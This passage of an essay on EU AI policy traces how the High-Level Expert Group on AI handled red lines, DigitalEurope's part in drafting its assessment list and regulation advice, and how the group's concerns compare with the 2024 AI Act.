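There were reasonable arguments against red lines apart from commercial interest. The guidelines covered uses as different as song recommendations and medical treatment, and the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence argued in its December draft that different situations needed different approaches. The same face-recognition software could be used to identify a fraudster or to track people home from a demonstration. A poorly defined ban either prohibits harmless uses or is easy to evade. The group also expected its understanding of the rules to change, and wrote that no ethics code could replace ethical reasoning about a particular case.

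Smuha reports that several commenters in the consultation wanted more emphasis on context. She adds that the group did not think a single approach to putting the principles into practice would suit every application, and she praises the EU's "regulatory humility" in learning before it made rules.

Metzinger answered that not everything is negotiable, least of all fundamental rights. Molavi (2019), replying to Smuha, also argued for effective red lines and for law that authorities could enforce. In their 2020 article, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh made a related point about the Commission's plan to focus on high-risk sectors. Attractive applications "easily begin to drift", they wrote, so a system that looks harmless where it is first used may do damage elsewhere. Even Hasselbalch, who was content with the guidelines, thought that Europe needed to draw a line in several areas, as it already did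 by refusing to fund research on some kinds of genetic modification.

The argument from context is strongest for identification, where the group could name legitimate uses. It is much weaker for general scoring of citizens' moral character by the state. The acceptable examples in the December draft, such as school systems and driving licences, are all narrower kinds of scoring, so a ban on general scoring need not have covered them. The members were also able to agree on firm language. In their June 2019 advice to governments and EU institutions, they opposed mass surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons and the rating of citizens, as Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported.

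## What DigitalEurope helped to draft, and how prohibitions returned

Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for the group's assessment list and for the chapter on regulation in its Policy and Investment Recommendations. She approached both with the view that companies should try out practical guidance first, and that lawmakers should look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules. The recommendations partly followed this approach, but they also called for an outright ban, less than three months after the group had published guidelines without red lines.

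### The assessment list

One question under the assessment list's fairness requirement is whether the organisation has a strategy or procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in both its data and its algorithm's design.

Suppose a company uses records of the people it hired over the past ten years to train software that ranks job applicants. If most of those hires were men, the software may learn to prefer men, or things more common in men's careers, such as having no long breaks from work. To answer the question properly, the company has to check who is in the records, compare the rankings of men and women with similar qualifications, and decide who will fix any difference it finds. But the question sets no limit on how large a difference is acceptable, and a company with a useless procedure can still answer yes.

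The trial ran through the second half of 2019. More than 350 organisations tested the list and sent comments, according to the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), the group planned to give the Commission a revised list in early 2020. The revised list did not come out until 17 July, with a prototype web tool.

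In *Unlocking the True Potential of AI Through Its Ethical Implementation*, a Capgemini interview given during the trial, Bonefeld-Dahl explained why she wanted one. She said politicians had discussed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for seven or eight years, yet many companies, especially small ones, were not ready when it took effect, and it slowed European industry down. This time she wanted companies and institutions to compare the guidance with their own work and with current law. If they found "missing links", lawmakers could add what was needed. She said she was not against regulation but wanted "things to be done right".

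She was in no hurry, however. When the interviewer asked about voluntary codes of conduct, she said it would take at least a year to know the results and advised people to "give it time". In *We need to be more ambitious*, a 2019 interview for the Austrian Science Fund's magazine scilog, she complained of "unfounded fears" and of policy based on populist views. She wanted "more time, studies, facts and dialogue" before any new rules on tax and other unsettled questions.

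Testing guidance before making it compulsory is sensible, but a trial among organisations that build or use AI mostly shows whether they can answer the questions. It is a poor way to learn about harm to rejected job applicants, who may not know that software ranked them.

The trial found missing links. According to the White Paper, existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but in many economic sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability (being able to reconstruct how a system reached a result) or human oversight. By Bonefeld-Dahl's test, these gaps were a reason to consider new rules.

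### Two drafters who disagreed

Her partner on the regulation chapter was Pachl, of the consumer organisation BEUC. Klöver and Fanta reported in April 2019 that the pair's preliminary talks were already heated, because DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. Pachl thought the main question was whether existing law could protect consumers in a market full of AI. She wanted to know who would be liable when several companies had contributed to a faulty product, how people could challenge automated decisions, and whether they had a right to know they were talking to a machine.

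The group's talks on legislation, on hold since November 2018, had not resumed when the Ethics Guidelines came out on 8 April. The Commission wanted the policy advice by June. Klöver and Fanta thought the pause suited DigitalEurope because it postponed binding rules. Vague wording is often the quickest way to settle a basic disagreement, and the pause left the two drafters about eleven weeks to settle theirs.

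Pachl later complained to EUobserver that the group's advice on regulation was "rather watered-down" compared with the rest of the document. She was one of the two people responsible for drafting that advice, so she knew what the group had given up, but she was also judging a compromise with an opponent.

### What the chapter recommends

The AI HLEG's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, published on 26 June 2019, is addressed to the EU institutions and member states. It covers eight areas, including governance and regulation, skills, data and funding.

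**Risk-based rules** become stricter as the possible harm increases, so a system that recommends songs faces fewer duties than one that helps diagnose cancer. *An EU Approach to AI* (Ní Cheallacháin, 2019), a summary for an Irish think tank, reports that the group suggested sorting uses of AI into "risk classes". For especially risky AI, the group wanted a precautionary approach, which lets authorities act before anyone has proved harm. It also preferred "principle-based" law, which sets a goal and lets companies choose how to reach it, and warned against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation".

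The group asked policymakers to start by mapping and evaluating all EU laws that were particularly relevant to AI. For example, it thought data protection law might be too strict in some ways and too weak in others. The rules could stop researchers from using public data, but their transparency requirements did not apply to non-personal data, even when an AI system used such data to make decisions about people.

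**Regulatory sandboxes** are supervised trials in which a company tests a new product or an authority tests a new rule under controlled conditions. A hospital might try out diagnostic software while a regulator watches, and both would learn where the law is unclear.

DigitalEurope could be happy with all three, but the group also asked policymakers to consider new regulation, including a compulsory "Trustworthy AI assessment" for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. This could have made something like the voluntary assessment list a legal duty. The group also proposed that the EU consider a new institution to advise on AI policy and oversee targets for AI applications with a large effect on individuals and society.

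The British trade association techUK, a member of DigitalEurope, objected to this part of the advice. In *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019), it welcomed the review of existing law but saw a contradiction between the warning against prescriptive rules and the later call for new regulation to address the "critical concerns" in the Ethics Guidelines. It thought the Commission should wait for the results of the trial first. The warning and the call for regulation are compatible, because a law can be flexible for most uses of AI and strict for a few. But techUK was right that the group had moved beyond a voluntary toolkit.

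### Bans in the same document

Three members of the expert group, including Virginia Dignum, had founded the Dutch organisation ALLAI. In ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, they listed fifteen "eye-catching" recommendations. The first was to ban AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals. Others were to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, counter commercial surveillance, and monitor and restrict automated lethal weapons. Another was to define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders. This brought back the term "red lines", which the group had removed from the Ethics Guidelines, but left the lines themselves to be defined later.

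These passages vary a good deal in firmness. The group plainly asked for a ban only in the passage on scoring. On surveillance, VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quoted the group's warning that a pervasive AI system for securing society "would be extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". A government could answer that its own system was neither extreme nor disproportionate. The group also asked for commercial surveillance to be "countered", but did not define how. Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019) took that passage to be aimed at Facebook.

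The limits of the scoring ban were also unclear. In an article for The Verge, *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, the journalist James Vincent asked whether the ban would cover insurers, lenders and social media platforms. He also questioned the scope of the group's statement that people should not face "unjustified personal, physical or mental tracking or identification". The group's examples included detecting emotions from a voice or face, but companies were already using such tools to monitor their employees.

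The group was more definite about disclosure. According to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019), it proposed "mandatory self-identification", under which organisations deploying an AI system would have to tell people it was not human.

The group avoided red lines in its Ethics Guidelines in April, after industry members refused the word "non-negotiable", but in June those members let it ask for a clear prohibition. The reason is uncertain, but most likely it is that the two documents had different audiences. Companies were expected to apply the Ethics Guidelines to their own products straight away, whereas the June advice was for governments, which would need years to legislate and could define the exceptions. Most European companies also had nothing to lose from a ban on Chinese-style citizen scoring.

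### How the members received it

On the day of publication, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) wrote that it "would disagree with some of the recommendations" but fully supported the overall approach. It did not say which ones it disagreed with, but highlighted those on skills, sandboxes, access to data and public investment, as well as regulation based on principles, proportionality, risk and existing law. It did not highlight the scoring ban, the compulsory assessment or the work on red lines. This does not prove that it opposed them, since an association naturally highlights what its members like most, but techUK's complaints are a plausible guide to what it disagreed with.

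Access Now, the digital-rights group, made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that the document's main aim was to get as much AI as possible into companies and public services as soon as possible, at the expense of safeguards. Fanny Hidvegi, its representative in the expert group, wanted "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" instead. Access Now applauded the scoring ban, the proposed limits on biometrics and the plan for red-line criteria, but feared that nobody would turn them into law.

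Such criticism irritated at least one other member of the group, Stefano Quintarelli, who replied to Vincent's article on an Italian mailing list. He pointed out that members could attach a dissenting opinion, but that some signed the text and then attacked it in public on the day it came out. Metzinger had done this with the Ethics Guidelines, and now Access Now had done it with the recommendations. His complaint about procedure is fair, but since some members who disagreed signed anyway, the lack of written dissents is weak evidence that the members agreed.

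### The White Paper and the claim that citizens were well protected

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 was its first outline of a possible law on AI. A draft leaked in January had suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, but the published version called only for a "broad European debate", MIT Technology Review reported. Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, told the magazine that the change was no surprise because the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. He was still disappointed, particularly after what he saw as a similarly weak report from the expert group.

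Metzinger and Coeckelbergh gave the White Paper a mixed review in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought its strongest proposal was to make AI products pass checks before companies could sell them in Europe. They disliked the plan to limit these checks to high-risk sectors, and compared this limit to a Trojan horse because anything not flagged as high-risk could enter the market and do damage later. They also objected that the White Paper ignored lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Commission had dropped the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics.

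DigitalEurope doubted the value of checks before sale, the proposal that the two philosophers liked best. In its response to the White Paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) argued that such checks "could be challenging in practice" and were often not the ideal solution. It preferred internal company procedures, industry standards and clearer guidance on existing law. In *Europe's digital and AI strategy*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2020) wrote that Europeans were already "better protected than citizens anywhere else" and that any new law should have "a laser-like focus" on the few areas that needed it.

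A month later, DIGITALEUROPE presented much the same view as a finding of the expert group. On 23 July 2020 the group published its last document, the Sectoral Considerations, which covered the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. *HLEGAI Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* says the group chose these sectors because AI was spreading quickly in them. In its announcement, DIGITALEUROPE said the group had found that Europeans were already "well protected" against harm and discrimination. It wrote that the real obstacles were shortages of skills, data and infrastructure.

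The rest of the announcement is more cautious. It quotes Bonefeld-Dahl as saying that citizens were well protected "in most cases". The background section attributes the finding to workshop participants, who were not the same people as the group's 50 or so members. The participants thought that existing law "combined with the learnings from the Ethics Guidelines" was a good framework. This is a much weaker claim, because the guidelines were voluntary and a patient or benefit claimant could not enforce them.

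The announcement was misleading as a general statement about European citizens. Workshops on three sectors could not establish how well the law protected people from lenders, insurers, social media companies or recruiters. Five months earlier, the Commission had reported that the trial of the group's assessment list had exposed gaps in the law on transparency, traceability and oversight. The group had also asked policymakers in 2019 to consider new regulation. DIGITALEUROPE's wording is best read as its own position on the White Paper, attributed to the group.

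The association and the philosophers also disagreed about how much the group had achieved. DigitalEurope called both of the group's main documents "influential" on the White Paper, while Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote that the Commission had mostly ignored the detailed proposals. These claims can both be true, because the White Paper kept the seven requirements and the idea of regulating by risk, which DigitalEurope cared about, but left out much of what the ethicists had wanted.

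### From critical concerns to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its impact assessment traces the preparatory work back to the creation of the expert group in 2018. But the proposal used only five of the group's seven requirements, according to EUobserver, and in a footnote the Commission dismissed environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act".

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, sets transparency requirements for others and leaves the rest unregulated. The table compares the Act with the five concerns in the group's December 2018 draft.

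| Concern in 2018 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Bans social scoring, by public or private bodies, that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated setting | Ban |
| Identification without consent | Bans live remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes | Ban with exceptions |
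| Covert AI | Requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Duty to disclose |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the law |
| Long-term risks | Requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models and report serious incidents | Duties, no ban |

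Scoring is the clearest case of a red line that became law. The Act also partly resolves Vincent's question about the ban's limits. The ban can apply to companies, but an ordinary credit score based on financial history is not automatically illegal. The rule on facial recognition is closer to the December 2018 draft, which accepted identification for some purposes, than to the general prohibition that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted.

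The AI Act is weakest on weapons, the one subject on which the published Ethics Guidelines had supported a ban. The expert group had reduced long-term risks to a footnote, but the Act's preamble mentions loss of control over AI, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models.

Some of the Act's prohibitions go beyond the 2018 list. One forbids using profiling alone to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime, though AI may still support a human assessment based on objective facts, as *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) explains. Another bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) describes products marketed as able to read employees' feelings from facial expressions, speech, posture or brain activity. The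 expert group had raised this kind of tracking in June 2019, but asked only that nobody be subjected to it without justification.

The Act requires high-risk systems to undergo the pre-sale checks that DigitalEurope had doubted. Recruitment software is high-risk, so the developer selling it to the company in the earlier example would have a legal duty to examine the training data for bias. The assessment list had included this only as a voluntary question.

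DigitalEurope took no clear position on the prohibitions in its statements while the group existed. In 2019 it neither endorsed nor rejected the scoring ban by name. In June 2020 Bonefeld-Dahl gave police use of facial recognition as an example of where "flexible rules" were needed, which suggests that she preferred conditions to a ban.
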